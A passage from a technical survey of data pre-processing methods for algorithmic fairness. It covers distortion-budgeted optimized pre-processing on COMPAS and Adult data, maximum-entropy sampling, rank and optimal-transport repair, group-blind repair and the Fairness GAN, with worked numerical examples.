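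This objective encourages edits to features as well as outcomes. Suppose again that the lender approved the 100 applicants in the strong credit band and refused the 100 in the weak band. If the lottery changes only outcomes, about 5% of records become strong but refused and another 5% weak but approved, and the total variation distance is 0.10. The lender can bring it back to zero by also moving each of these 20 people to the credit band that matches their new outcome, but they then have a false credit band as well as a changed decision. Only the penalty for changing the credit band discourages this.

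### Why a solver can find the best table

The unknowns are the probabilities in the table. Each group's new approval rate is a weighted sum of these probabilities, and so is the expected distortion of each row. The limit on discrimination is also linear once both sides are multiplied by the second group's rate. Any mixture of two tables that meet the limits therefore meets them too. The KL divergence and total variation distance are convex, so the mixture scores no worse than the average of the two. Every local optimum is therefore a global one, and standard software finds the best table or establishes that no table meets both limits.

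The problem becomes harder if the trained model may not see S. Ŷ can meet the limit across groups while a model that knows only X̂ still predicts different rates for them. For the limit to hold for the model's predictions too, Ŷ must depend on S only through X̂, which makes the problem non-convex. One approach is to keep the original relation between features and outcomes and solve only for new features, but this may have no solution. The other is to alternate between solving for the features and solving for the outcomes, but this may not find the best table.

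### Guarantees from a limited sample

The method treats the proportions in the data set as the true ones. When it transforms other people from the same population, the guarantees on discrimination and utility therefore weaken. If there are n records and m possible combinations of S, X and Y, the conference version shows that, with high probability, the extra discrimination and loss of utility are at most about

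√((m/n) · log(1 + n/m)),

up to a constant factor and a term for the chosen level of confidence. The preprint had left m inside an unspecified constant. A referee objected that m at least doubles with every additional yes/no attribute, so the number of records needed grows exponentially.

In the first experiment below, m is 144 and n is about 5,000, so the expression is about 0.32, roughly three times the experiment's ε of 0.1. The theorem alone therefore guarantees little here, although bounds of this kind are usually pessimistic and the real error may be much smaller.

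Sample size does not affect the distortion budgets, because they apply to the table itself. Each row meets its budget whether the record is common or rare in the population. The guarantee to individuals is therefore firmer than the guarantee to groups, at least for people whose outcome is known when the table is applied.

### Editing records of reoffending

Calmon and colleagues tested the method on ProPublica's COMPAS data about criminal defendants. They kept three features: age band (under 25, 25–45, over 45), number of prior crimes (0, 1–3, more than 3) and whether the current charge was a felony or a misdemeanour. The protected attributes were race (African-American or Caucasian) and gender. The outcome recorded whether the person reoffended, so here Y = 1 is the unfavourable value. These categories give 144 rows and 36 columns, or 5,184 probabilities to solve for.

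The preprint lists these prices:

| Change to a record | Price |
|---|---|
| Age or prior crimes, by one band | 1 |
| Felony to misdemeanour, or the reverse | 2 |
| Reoffended to did not reoffend | 2 |
| Age or prior crimes, by more than one band | 10,000 |
| Did not reoffend to reoffended | 10,000 |

A penalty of 10,000 effectively bans a change, because a limit of 0.5 on the expected penalty allows that change a probability of at most 1 in 20,000. The method can therefore close the gaps almost only by lowering the recorded rates of reoffending in the groups where they are high.

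With a uniform budget of 0.25, the problem had no solution once ε fell to about 0.2. Above 0.59, the original data already met the discrimination limit and needed no changes. (The rates below give a slightly higher threshold, 0.62.) Between about 0.2 and 0.59, the loss of utility rose smoothly as ε decreased.

For their main results, Calmon and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and the budget to 0.5:

| Group | Recorded reoffending before | After |
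|---|---|---|
| African-American men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| Caucasian men | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| African-American women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| Caucasian women | 36.7% | 36.7% |

The highest rate is now 1.10 times the lowest, exactly at the limit, and the KL divergence from the original data is only 0.021. Nearly all the change is in the records of African-American men. At least 32% of those who had reoffended are now recorded as not having done so.

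That share is too large for the published penalties. With a penalty of 2 for each changed record, a budget of 0.5 allows at most 25% of these records to change, which would lower the rate only to 44.5%. The conference version also states a penalty of 2, but its main experiment uses race alone, with different budgets, and doesn't explain the figures. A penalty of 1 would explain them, because half of the records could then change under the budget of 0.5. It would also explain why a solution disappeared near ε = 0.2 under the budget of 0.25. Under that budget, the rate for African-American men could fall no lower than 44.5%, which is 1.21 times the rate for Caucasian women. With a penalty of 2, solutions would already have run out at about ε = 0.41. The experiment therefore probably used a penalty of 1, although both papers state 2.

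The table of probabilities also shows whose records the method changes. For young African-American men who had reoffended, the most likely change was to the outcome, followed by a move from the under-25 age band to the 25–45 band. The same two changes were less likely for young Caucasian men who had reoffended. The records of young African-American men who had not reoffended mostly stayed the same, though some moved to the older band.

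These moves affect the statistics of people whose own records stay the same. Among Caucasian men aged 25–45 with one to three prior crimes, recorded reoffending rose, even though the penalties almost rule out changing anyone's outcome to "reoffended". It probably rose because younger men who had reoffended were moved into the 25–45 age band.

Reversing a biased loan refusal corrects a decision, but the COMPAS outcome is meant to record a fact, whether police arrested the person again. Changing it can mean recording that someone who was arrested again was not. That is easier to defend if the arrests themselves reflect biased policing. Calmon and colleagues leave that question aside and present the experiment as a test of technical feasibility.

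### Editing incomes

The second experiment used the Adult data, with age in decades and years of education as features and high or low income as the outcome. The protected attributes were gender and race (white or minority). This time the budgets limited the probability of particular changes. Income could drop from high to low with a probability of at most 0.1, and age could change by one decade with a probability of at most 0.05. The budgets prohibited larger changes in age, any reduction in education and any increase in education of more than one year.

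With ε at 0.15, each group's rate of high income had to be close to the overall rate. The sum of the absolute differences between the old and new distributions was only 0.014. The method raised the share of women with high incomes, most of all among well-educated older women and younger women with eight years of education. It lowered the share among men by much less and slightly raised the share among minorities.

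The penalties assigned to different changes explain part of this pattern. Changing a low income to a high one carried no penalty as long as the person's age stayed the same, so no limit on penalties, however strict, restricted how many women's incomes the method could raise. Someone who regards a raised income as harmless may accept this, but it means that a low-income person's record can show a high income with any probability.

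The limit on discrimination applies only to the groups as a whole, so the rate for a smaller set of people, such as women in their fifties with a degree, can change by far more than 15%.

### The effect on trained models

In the conference version, the researchers trained logistic regression and random forest classifiers on the transformed data. For COMPAS, with race as the only protected attribute, the budget was 0.4 for African-Americans and 0.3 for Caucasians. For Adult, the protected attribute was gender. The researchers tried ε at 0.05 and 0.1 and compared the results with those from leaving the data unchanged, deleting S, and learning fair representations (LFR), a 2013 method by Zemel and colleagues that recodes each person's features.

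Discrimination in the classifiers' decisions was close to the chosen ε on both data sets, but not exactly equal to it, because a classifier only approximates the outcomes it learns from. Deleting S greatly reduced discrimination on Adult but left much of it on COMPAS.

The paper plots accuracy as the AUC for predicting Y. With logistic regression, all the methods score between roughly 0.675 and 0.715 on COMPAS and between 0.76 and 0.82 on Adult. The range is slightly wider for random forests. The method therefore reduced AUC by at most a few hundredths. One referee still thought the loss significant because it was much larger than the difference between the two kinds of classifier.

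On COMPAS, LFR produced less discrimination and a higher AUC than the method of Calmon and colleagues. They suggest that LFR benefits from being free to search for any representation, while their method has to return records in the original format and stay within the limits on how far each record may change. On Adult, LFR with its recommended settings reduced discrimination only slightly. The researchers didn't tune LFR for the comparison, so neither result shows which method is better at its best. They also didn't measure how LFR treats individuals, so the experiments don't show how much individual protection their method gains by giving up accuracy.

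### Prices set by hand and outcomes set by chance

Someone has to choose a penalty for each kind of change and a limit on the penalty for each kind of record. Calmon and colleagues chose values they considered reasonable for a demonstration and expect practitioners to set their own. One NIPS referee asked for guidelines or default values, and another asked how sensitive the results are to these choices. The COMPAS figures suggest that they are very sensitive. Raising the penalty for a changed outcome from 1 to 2 raises the lowest achievable limit on discrimination from about 0.2 to about 0.4.

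If the budgets are too tight for the chosen ε, no table can satisfy both, and the practitioner must loosen one of the limits and try again. This makes the conflict between the two aims visible, whereas a method that only penalised distortion would always return an answer. In a short guide to the code, also titled *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, Calmon, Wei and colleagues say that the software checks whether a solution exists before it continues.

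The guide also advises keeping the number of categories within each attribute low. Every additional yes/no feature doubles both the rows and the columns, so the number of unknowns quadruples. The 5,184 probabilities in the COMPAS experiment would become 20,736 with one more yes/no feature and more than five million with five. Coarser bands keep the table small but hide differences, because two people in the same band count as identical and a change within a band isn't counted as a change.

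Because the method draws each new record at random, identical people can end up with different records. If two approved applicants in group A have the same features and each has a one-in-six chance of losing the approval, the chance that exactly one of them loses it is 2 × 1/6 × 5/6, or 28%. The Lipschitz condition of Dwork and colleagues allows this because it compares probabilities, which are the same for both applicants, but the one who is refused may still consider it unfair. If the lender reruns the transformation with new random draws, a different set of people loses approval.

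### Drawing new records from a fair distribution

Celis, Keswani and Vishnoi (2019), in *Data preprocessing to mitigate bias*, developed an alternative for data with many features. It constructs a fair probability distribution over all possible records and draws an artificial data set from it, rather than editing existing records.

The procedure first weights the original records to equalise outcomes between the groups, using a method adapted from Kamiran and Calders. Each record's weight is the total number of people with its outcome divided by the number with that outcome in the person's group. In the loan example, approved applicants get a weight of 100/60 (1.67) in A and 100/40 (2.5) in B. Refused applicants get 2.5 in A and 1.67 in B. Each combination of group and outcome then has a total weight of 100, so the weighted approval rate is 50% in both groups.

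Weighting alone gives parity without changing any record. However, it works only if the learning algorithm accepts weights, and it leaves every biased refusal in the data. Celis and colleagues object that weighting cannot produce combinations of features missing from the sample, so a classifier trained on weighted data may not generalise well.

They therefore mix the weighted data with a uniform distribution, which gives every possible record the same probability. In their experiments each part contributes half. The result, q, is the starting point for a maximum-entropy problem: find the distribution that is closest to q in KL divergence and has chosen averages for each feature, usually those of the weighted data or of the original data with equal-sized groups. For records written as lists of d zeros and ones, the solution has the form

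p(r) = q(r) · exp(λ₁r₁ + … + λ_d r_d) / Z,

where r is a record, r₁ to r_d are its entries and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only the d numbers λ₁ to λ_d are unknown, although there are 2^d possible records. The solver still has to sum over all of these records, but the sum splits into two easy parts. The uniform part is a product of d short sums, and the weighted part involves only the records in the data.

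This greatly affects the size of problem a computer can handle. Celis and colleagues used a version of COMPAS with 19 attributes and about 140 billion possible records. Their method took 40 seconds on an ordinary computer, while the method of Calmon and colleagues was infeasible. On the small version with 144 combinations, Celis and colleagues' method took 2.5 seconds and Calmon and colleagues' took 25.

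They also trained decision trees on data from both methods. Each cell in the table below gives two numbers. The first is the lower group's rate of the relevant predicted outcome divided by the higher group's rate, so 1 means parity. The second is the share of correct predictions on original records not used in training.

| Data set and protected attribute | Original data | Calmon and colleagues | Maximum entropy |
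|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 0.36; 80% | 0.97; 77% | 0.95; 77% |
| Small COMPAS, gender | 0.72; 66% | 0.93; 66% | 0.95; 64% |
| Small COMPAS, race | 0.75; 66% | 0.85; 58% | 0.96; 65% |
| Large COMPAS, gender | 0.73; 65% | infeasible | 0.88; 63% |
| Large COMPAS, race | 0.72; 66% | infeasible | 0.91; 64% |

The two methods have similar accuracy and ratios except on race in the small COMPAS data, where the budgeted method lost eight points of accuracy and its ratio varied widely across the five training-test splits. The budgeted method stayed much closer to the original distribution on both small COMPAS tasks. Its KL divergence was 0.02 on each, while the other method's was 0.35 for gender and 0.13 for race.

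Celis and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the ratio in the artificial data. The bound gets lower as the final distribution moves away from q. For gender, the bound was 0.85 on the small COMPAS data and only 0.23 on Adult, while the measured ratio was 0.98 on both.

The maximum-entropy method has no distortion budget, because an artificial record has no original to compare it with. Celis and colleagues count this as an advantage for privacy. The method also uses the protected attribute only to prepare the training data, so the model can judge new applicants on their unaltered records. But it cannot help a bank that needs a corrected record for each existing customer. Random replacement attaches false records to real people. Drawing artificial people to train a model avoids this, but does not guarantee how the model will treat any particular person.

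### Limiting errors in the outcome instead

In *Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning*, Khodadadian, Ghassami and Kiyavash (2021) take an existing classifier as fixed and look for the random change to people's features that minimises discrimination in its decisions, given a limit on distortion. They mainly measure discrimination by the violation of equalized odds, but the results also hold for demographic parity.

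They prove that as the permitted distortion rises, the least achievable discrimination falls, at a rate that never increases, until it reaches zero. If total variation measures the discrimination, the curve consists of straight segments and the problem is a linear program, which can be solved efficiently. In the loan example, the curve falls in a single straight line from a gap of 0.20 at q = 0 to zero at q = 1/6.

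In this work, however, distortion means the expected difference between the classifier's decision and the true outcome, so a person's features can change by any amount if the decision is correct. One theorem states that if the classifier always approves one record and always refuses another, changing the features can reproduce the effect of any post-processing of the decisions, because the transformation can submit one of these two records in place of the applicant's own. A stricter version limits the expected distortion for each set of features x, but that limit also concerns only the decision. To keep the record recognisable, the penalties must cover changes to the features, as they do in the method of Calmon and colleagues.

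### The method in software

IBM included the budgeted method in its open-source fairness toolkit. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), which introduced the toolkit, lists nine algorithms for reducing bias, from eight published papers. The AIF360 (2018) source code requires the user to supply the distortion function, the budgets and ε. It then solves for the table and draws a new record for each person, and fixing the random seed makes the draws repeatable. The code also sets probabilities below one in 100 million to zero, which removes the least likely of the changes with very high distortion values.

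Users of the AIF360 toolkit normally specify a privileged and an unprivileged group. According to the toolkit's documentation, this method ignores that choice and reduces the differences between all combinations of groups in the data. A user who wants to reduce only the gap between men and women may therefore also change records to reduce gaps between races, if the data set lists race as a protected attribute.

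Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, reviewed the documentation of 20 tools for reducing bias, including this one. They could not find which kinds of data set it accepts, which kinds of protected attribute it can handle or whether it guarantees fairness. In their own information sheet for version 0.6.1, they state that it guarantees fairness for the transformed data set, but not for the decisions of a model trained on it. Lale, another Python library, also has a version of the method, but its documentation describes that version as work in progress that has not yet passed a test.

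## Moving each group toward a shared distribution at the lowest cost

A distortion budget limits how much each record may change, but someone has to set the limits and decide how heavily each kind of change counts. Other methods instead require the features to have the same distribution in both groups, and change the records as little as possible to achieve this. Most of these methods change the features X and leave the recorded outcome Y alone.

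### Repairing a score by rank

Feldman and colleagues' method repairs one numerical feature at a time. It first finds a person's rank within their own group, meaning the share of the group that scores no higher. It then replaces the person's value with the value at the same rank in a distribution common to all groups. If F_s(x) is the rank of x in group s, and Q(u) is the common value at rank u, the repaired value is

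x̂ = Q(F_s(x)).

To find Q(u), the method takes the value at rank u in each group and uses the median of these values.

Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with invented SAT scores. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The common distribution has a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A man with 500 and a woman with 750 are each two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get 625. But a woman with 500 is half a standard deviation below the female average, so her score falls to 437.5, which is 187.5 points below the new score of the man who also started with 500.

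After a full repair, the feature alone provides no information about group membership. People also keep their rank within their group, so a lender should still be able to choose stronger applicants over weaker ones.

The repair can still destroy useful information. On the German credit data, with age as the protected attribute, it cut a classifier's accuracy (averaged over the two outcomes) from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. On Adult, accuracy fell only from 74% to 72%. Feldman and colleagues therefore also offer partial repair, which moves each value a fraction t of the way to its fully repaired value:

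x̂_t = (1 − t)x + t·x̂.

Moving people part of the way by value also keeps the order within each group. Another version that was tried moves them part of the way by rank, but it can swap the order of two members of the same group.

### Optimal transport and the barycentre

With only two groups, the median does not determine a unique common distribution. If the value at some rank is 400 in one group and 550 in the other, any common value from 400 to 550 requires 150 points of total movement. The same tie appeared with approval rates, where every common rate from 40% to 60% required 20 changes. Squaring the distances breaks the tie. Moving both values 75 points gives a sum of squared distances of 11,250, while moving one value 150 points gives 22,500.

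Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. If cost is squared distance, the lowest average cost of moving distribution P onto distribution Q is

W²(P, Q) = min E‖X − X′‖²,

where the minimum is over all ways of pairing people X from P with destinations X′ in Q. W is called the Wasserstein distance. (The earthmover distance averages the distances without squaring them.) The Wasserstein barycentre of groups A and B is the distribution Q that minimises

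π_A W²(P_A, Q) + π_B W²(P_B, Q),

where P_A and P_B are the groups' distributions and π_A and π_B are their shares of the population. No other common distribution requires less squared movement.

*Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) develops a repair scheme for any number of numerical features, with the barycentre as the target. Later papers usually cite the 2019 version, as Gordaliza and colleagues. For a single feature, the scheme is the same as repair by rank, where the two groups' values at each rank are replaced by their weighted average.

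The trade-off between parity and movement can be computed. Giving both groups the same distribution requires an average squared movement of at least π_A π_B W²(P_A, P_B), which is achieved by moving everyone to the barycentre. Moving everyone a fraction t of the way requires t² times as much and leaves a distance of (1 − t)W between the groups. For example, moving everyone halfway halves the distance and requires a quarter of the average squared movement of a full repair.

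*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) restates a similar result for a model's predicted scores. The smallest average squared change that gives exact parity equals the unfairness of the original scores, measured as the average squared distance between each group's score distribution and the barycentre. To reduce that unfairness to a quarter, scores must move halfway to their values under exact parity.

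Del Barrio and colleagues also give an upper bound on the accuracy lost through repair. It grows with the square root of the average squared movement, which is their argument for choosing the barycentre. However, the classifier in their proof still uses S after the repair, so the bound covers only the loss from moving the features. Suppose the features have the same distribution in two equally sized groups, A and B, and do not help predict repayment, but 60% of A and 40% of B repay. No record has to move, so the bound is zero. Yet the lowest possible error rate is 40% for a classifier that uses S and 50% for one that does not.

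### Two groups and one score

Suppose A and B are the same size and their credit scores are normally distributed with variance 1 and means of 2 in A and 0 in B. The barycentre is then a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. Full repair lowers every score in A by 1 and raises every score in B by 1. Repair by a fraction t moves every score by t and leaves a gap of 2(1 − t) between the means.

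In the table, the lender approves scores above 1. The BER column gives the lowest balanced error rate anyone could achieve when guessing the group from the score.

| Repair (t) | Gap between means | Approved in A | Approved in B | Lowest BER | Applicant from A who scored 1 | Applicant from B who scored 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 84% | 16% | 0.16 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 69% | 31% | 0.31 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
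| 0.75 | 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 2 |

Meeting the 80% rule takes a t of about 0.86.

Within each group, the repair preserves the order of individuals and, in this example, the exact distances between their scores. No score moves by more than 1, whereas random replacement could move a score anywhere.

Moving both groups to the shared distribution changes how applicants from different groups rank against each other. If an applicant from A and one from B both scored 1, the first ends up at 0 and the second at 2. Any applicant from A who led one from B by less than 2 points now trails. This reversal occurs in 42% of all pairs with one person from each group. About a third of A, those who scored between 1 and 2, lose their approval.

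When the groups have different spreads, some people also move much further than others. In the SAT example, a woman who scored 350 loses 25 points and a woman who scored 750 loses 125. The barycentre minimises the average squared movement but, unlike a distortion budget, it does not limit how far any one person can move.

The weights also affect how far each group moves. If A made up three quarters of the applicants, the barycentre would have a mean of 1.5, so A's scores would fall by 0.5 and B's would rise by 1.5. Moving the smaller group further keeps the total transport cost lower. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) gives the groups equal weight in its fairness experiments. In this example, equal weights would move both groups by 1.

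Another option is to leave the privileged group unchanged and move only the disadvantaged groups onto its distribution. *Fair mapping* (Gambs, 2022) argues for this because an intermediate distribution may not exist in the real world, and moving people to it could, for instance, give someone who only finished high school a doctorate. It trains a neural network, based on a Wasserstein GAN, to do the mapping. In the example with equal groups, B's scores would rise by 2 and A's would stay the same. The average movement would still be 1, but the average squared movement would double.

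### Whether rank is the right comparison

Repair by rank treats two people as equal if they did equally well relative to their own groups. The case for this is strongest when the groups are equally capable and the gap in scores has another cause, such as a biased test or worse schools. In that case, if an applicant from each group scored 1, the applicant from B did better than 84% of people who faced the same obstacles, while the applicant from A did better than only 16% of a group that faced fewer. On this view, the repair corrects a misleading measure of ability.

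Some institutions already select people this way. Texas admits the top tenth of every high school class to the University of Texas, and Feldman and colleagues point out that this ranks students within groups, with each school as a group.

The argument fails if the original score means the same thing in both groups. If two applicants, one from each group, both scored 1 and are equally likely to repay, moving one to 0 and the other to 2 misdescribes both, and the lender may reject a safer applicant and approve a riskier one. The lender cannot tell from the scores alone which case applies. It could check whether people with equal scores repay equally often, but past repayment may reflect unequal loan terms.

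Even if the group's disadvantage is real, its members do not share it equally. A wealthy applicant from B receives the same extra point as a poor one. A person's rank also depends on who else is in the data. If the highest-scoring tenth of B went to another bank, everyone left in B would rise in rank and receive a higher repaired score, though nothing about them had changed.

Repair also raises a legal problem. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court found that a city had subjected the majority to disparate treatment by setting aside the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their disparate impact. Feldman and colleagues call this a circularity that any repair has to address.

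### When partial repair leaves the groups recognisable

Partial repair brings the groups closer but may not make them harder to tell apart. In an example based on one by del Barrio and colleagues, group A's scores are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and group B's between −2 and −1. A two-thirds repair moves A's scores to between 0 and 1 and B's to between −1 and 0. Each person's group can still be told from their score, and a lender with a cut-off at 0 would approve everyone in A and nobody in B.

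Random repair fully repairs each record with probability t and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A share t of each group then follows the common distribution, so the total variation distance between the groups' distributions is at most 1 − t.

In an experiment on the Adult dataset, logistic regression met the 80% rule, allowing for sampling error, at t = 0.3 with random repair and t = 0.55 with ordinary partial repair. Its error rate was 20.7% with random repair and 21.4% with ordinary partial repair. A random forest needed t = 0.5 with either method, and its error rate was 19.3% with random repair and 20.8% with ordinary partial repair.

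Random repair does not preserve the order within groups, though. At t = 0.5 in the example with normal scores, two members of B who both scored 0.5 can end up at 0.5 and 1.5. The average squared movement is half that of a full repair, compared with a quarter for ordinary partial repair, yet the approval rates are only slightly closer, at 67% and 33% instead of 69% and 31%. Random repair helps most when the groups barely overlap.

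### One feature at a time or all together

Repairing each feature separately can miss differences in how the features combine in each group. Suppose half of each group has a high income and half has high savings. In group A, the people with high incomes also have high savings, while in group B they have low savings. Each feature already has the same distribution in both groups, so separate repairs would change nothing. But anyone who sees both features can tell which group a person belongs to.

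A joint repair moves the whole record at once. If the groups are the same size, it matches each member of A to a member of B to minimize the total squared distance, then moves both to their midpoint. People with several features have no single rank order to preserve, so *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo, 2025) relies instead on cyclical monotonicity, which means that no set of people could reduce their total squared movement by exchanging destinations. This is weaker than keeping the order on every feature, so someone with a higher income than another person and the same savings could still end up with lower savings.

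When the groups differ in size, some people have several matches. Averaging a person's destinations gives one record per person but leaves the groups slightly different. The groups match exactly if each such record is split into weighted copies, one for each destination, but a bank that needs one record per customer cannot use the result directly.

Del Barrio and colleagues compared these options on Adult. They trained two models on the unaltered records of 27,325 people, using five numerical features, and tested them on the records of another 2,500 people before and after repair. Each cell below gives the share of women predicted to have a high income divided by the share of men, followed by the error rate.

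| Test records | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50; 20.6% | 0.48; 16.8% |
| Features repaired separately | 0.94; 21.3% | 1.09; 21.5% |
| Joint repair, averaged | 0.94; 21.8% | 1.10; 22.7% |
| Joint repair, split records | 1.00; 20.8% | 1.00; 20.5% |

Splitting the records gives a ratio of exactly 1 because the repaired test records are the same for both groups. The other repairs' ratios are statistically compatible with 1. With logistic regression, splitting the records led to only about 14 fewer errors in 2,500 than separate repairs, and averaged joint repair did worse than separate repairs with both models. So the experiment doesn't show that joint repair is always better. Training the models on repaired records might also have changed the error rates.

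*Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (2025) repairs the features and the outcome together and, on data sets including Adult and COMPAS, tests this against repairing the features alone. Its fairness experiments, like those in *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching*, compare methods by predictive performance and group gaps, so they do not show which method changes individual records least.

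### Categories, small groups and new applicants

Joint repair also needs a common scale for the features, because squared distance otherwise depends on the units. Measuring income in cents instead of dollars would multiply the squared distance for any change in income by 10,000. Feldman and colleagues rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1, but that is also a choice, because it treats a change across the full range of ages as equal to one across the full range of incomes.

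Unordered categories such as occupation are harder to adjust because they have no midpoint between, for example, nurse and electrician. Feldman and colleagues removed such features from their data, and del Barrio and colleagues left all eight of the Adult dataset's categorical attributes out of their models. Adding these features back may also restore information about gender. Transport can still move people between categories if someone sets a cost for each change, much as Calmon and colleagues did.

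According to *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026), the database repair method Capuchin enforces a causal definition of fairness with as few changes to records as possible. Its successor, OTClean, also uses optimal transport to limit the shift in the overall distribution.

Ranks within a small group are coarse. Feldman and colleagues divide every group into as many bands as the smallest group has members, and give everyone in a band the same repaired value. If B had five members and A had 500, the 500 people in A would have only five different repaired values.

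People who apply after the repair also need repaired values. Solving the transport problem again for each new batch is slow, since the time grows with the cube of the number of records, so De-Diego and colleagues extend the existing repair to new people. The simplest version gives a newcomer one of the repaired values already in the data, so two nearly identical newcomers on either side of a boundary can receive quite different values. A second version smooths out these jumps and satisfies a Lipschitz condition within each group, with a constant that depends on the data. They recommend the simple version for large groups, the smooth one for small groups, and a mixture where the data are dense only in places. All three assume that newcomers resemble the people already in the data.

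*Optimal Transport for Fairness* (2024) addresses a similar task on a larger scale, using a small research data set to work out repairs for a large archive. The repairs make features independent of S only among people who match on other chosen attributes. For example, income might still differ between racial groups overall, but not among people with the same education.

### Repair without knowing each person's group

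Most of the repairs described so far require each applicant's protected attribute, which lenders often do not have and in many cases are not allowed to ask for. Fair mapping needs it only while training the network. The method in *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* (Zhou and Mareček, 2023) does not need it in any individual record.

One method applies the same randomised rule to everyone, so the chance of moving from one value to another does not depend on the group. Finding the rule requires the distribution of the feature in each group, which might come from a census. The best rule is the one that changes the data least while giving both groups the same distribution, or nearly the same for a partial repair. The target can be the barycentre, or it can be the distribution of the data used to train an existing model, so that the model keeps working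 without retraining.

Repairing the data without knowing each applicant's group can require changing far more records. In the loan example, 60 of 100 applicants in A and 40 of 100 in B are in the strong credit band. Suppose the rule gives strong applicants a strong record with probability p and weak applicants a strong record with probability q. The groups' shares of strong records are then 0.6p + 0.4q and 0.4p + 0.6q, which are equal only if p = q, so every applicant must have the same chance of a strong record, whatever their original record was. If that chance is 50%, the lender changes 100 records on average, compared with 20 when it knows the groups. As Khodadadian and colleagues point out for their own method, a rule that can use S can always do at least as well as one that can't, because using S is optional.

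When scores can take more than two values, a single rule for both groups can preserve more information, but not always the order of the scores. In the example with normal scores, group A is ahead at every rank. It would stay ahead if higher scores always led to better prospects, so the rule must either break the order or give everyone the same chances of each new score. For example, replacing each score with its distance from 1 makes the distributions match, because the two groups are mirror images around that point. But it also makes applicants who scored −1 and 3 indistinguishable.

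A group-blind rule gives identical people the same chances, though not necessarily the same result. Repair by rank lacks this protection, but it preserves the order within each group, which the group-blind rule does not.

The method also requires the records to be an unbiased sample of the population that the group distributions describe. Zhou and Mareček had no separate population figures for their experiments, so they calculated the distributions from the same records they repaired. People choose whether to apply for a loan, so a lender's applicants may differ considerably from the population counted in a census. The experiments do not show how large a gap would remain in that case.

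## What a GAN discriminator does and does not constrain

Distortion budgets and transport costs both need a distance between records, which is hard to define sensibly for photographs. Shifting a photo of a face one pixel to the left changes most of the pixel values but doesn't change the person shown. In *Fairness GAN*, Sattigeri, Hoffman and colleagues (2018) turned to GANs because existing pre-processing methods did not scale to images and would be unlikely to produce realistic ones. They also argued that a GAN inherently limits individual distortion, without a distance, budget or penalty.

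### How the Fairness GAN works

The generator receives random noise z and a value s of the protected attribute, and returns an image and an outcome:

(X̂, Ŷ) = G(s, z).

A second network estimates four probabilities: that an image and its outcome are a real pair, that an image is real, that an image belongs to group s, and that an outcome belongs to group s. The first two make it a realism discriminator. Training the generator means lowering the sum of four averages over the generated data:

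E[log P(generated | X̂, Ŷ)] + E[log P(generated | X̂)] − E[log P(S = s | X̂)] + E[log P(S = s | Ŷ)].

| Term | What lowers the generator's loss |
|---|---|
| Joint realism | The image and outcome look like a real pair |
| Image realism | The image looks real on its own |
| Class loss | The image makes the group easy to recognise |
| Fairness loss | The outcome makes the group hard to guess |

The class loss comes from an earlier GAN that produced images of a requested class, such as daisies. Scoring images separately from outcomes lets the method train on extra images that have no recorded outcome. A second version of the method, aimed at equality of opportunity, applies the fairness loss only to records with a favourable outcome.

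The fairness loss conflicts with joint realism. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, annotators labelled about 65% of the women's photos and 25% of the men's as attractive, judging by the error rates that Sattigeri and colleagues report. If the generator uses the same rate for both groups, it produces too many men labelled attractive, or too few women, to match the data, and the discriminator can learn to detect the mismatch. The generator could hide it by making the men look more like women, but that would raise the class loss. The formula weights all four terms equally, so users cannot adjust the balance between fairness and realism.

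As the formulas stand, the fairness loss uses a network that predicts the group from the outcome and trains only on real data. For the lender's 200 applicants, this network would learn that an approved applicant has a 60% chance of belonging to group A and a refused applicant a 40% chance. The generator then gets the lowest fairness loss by refusing everyone in A and approving everyone in B. That reverses the gap instead of closing it, and only the joint realism term discourages it.

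### The claim about individual distortion

Calmon and colleagues called for limits on both group discrimination and individual distortion. Sattigeri and colleagues cite them on this point and use the fairness loss to limit group discrimination. They argue that the discriminator naturally controls individual distortion because it is trained to distinguish real samples from generated ones, and they conclude that "we do not need any further explicit machinery for individual fairness".

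A realism discriminator rules out some bad edits. If a generator gave a 20-year-old applicant a 30-year credit history, the discriminator could learn to recognise the record as generated, because no real record looks like that. Under a distortion budget, someone would have to think of this combination and assign it a penalty. A discriminator learns to detect such combinations from the data, which is an advantage for images.

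However, the discriminator scores each record without seeing the original, so it cannot detect when a plausible record has replaced the wrong person's. If the generator replaced the 20-year-old's whole file with a 55-year-old's, the 30-year credit history would fit the new age. Replacing everyone's record with one drawn at random from the whole data set would leave both realism terms at their ideal values.

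A discriminator on its own pushes the generated distribution towards the real one, and nothing in that goal refers to a person.

### A generator that starts from noise

The Fairness GAN's generator starts from noise and a group label, so a generated record has no original to compare it with. Its individual distortion is therefore undefined, and a discriminator cannot control it.

The distance from each generated record to the closest real one can be measured, but the closest real record is not the source of the generated one, and several generated records may have the same closest real record. A small distance would mainly be a reason to suspect that the generator had memorised someone's data.

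Individual fairness can be assessed in generated data by comparing two records with similar features and checking whether they have similar chances of a favourable outcome. But a generator that matches the real distribution perfectly also copies the real relation between features and outcomes. If the lender approved 90% of applicants with a credit score of 600 and 10% of those with 599, a perfect generator reproduces that jump and therefore also breaches the Lipschitz condition. Where its generated decisions treat similar people alike, they do so because the original decisions did.

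### A generator that starts from a record

A lender could instead feed each applicant's record into the generator and use the output as that applicant's new record. Distortion is then well defined, but the discriminator still does not constrain it.

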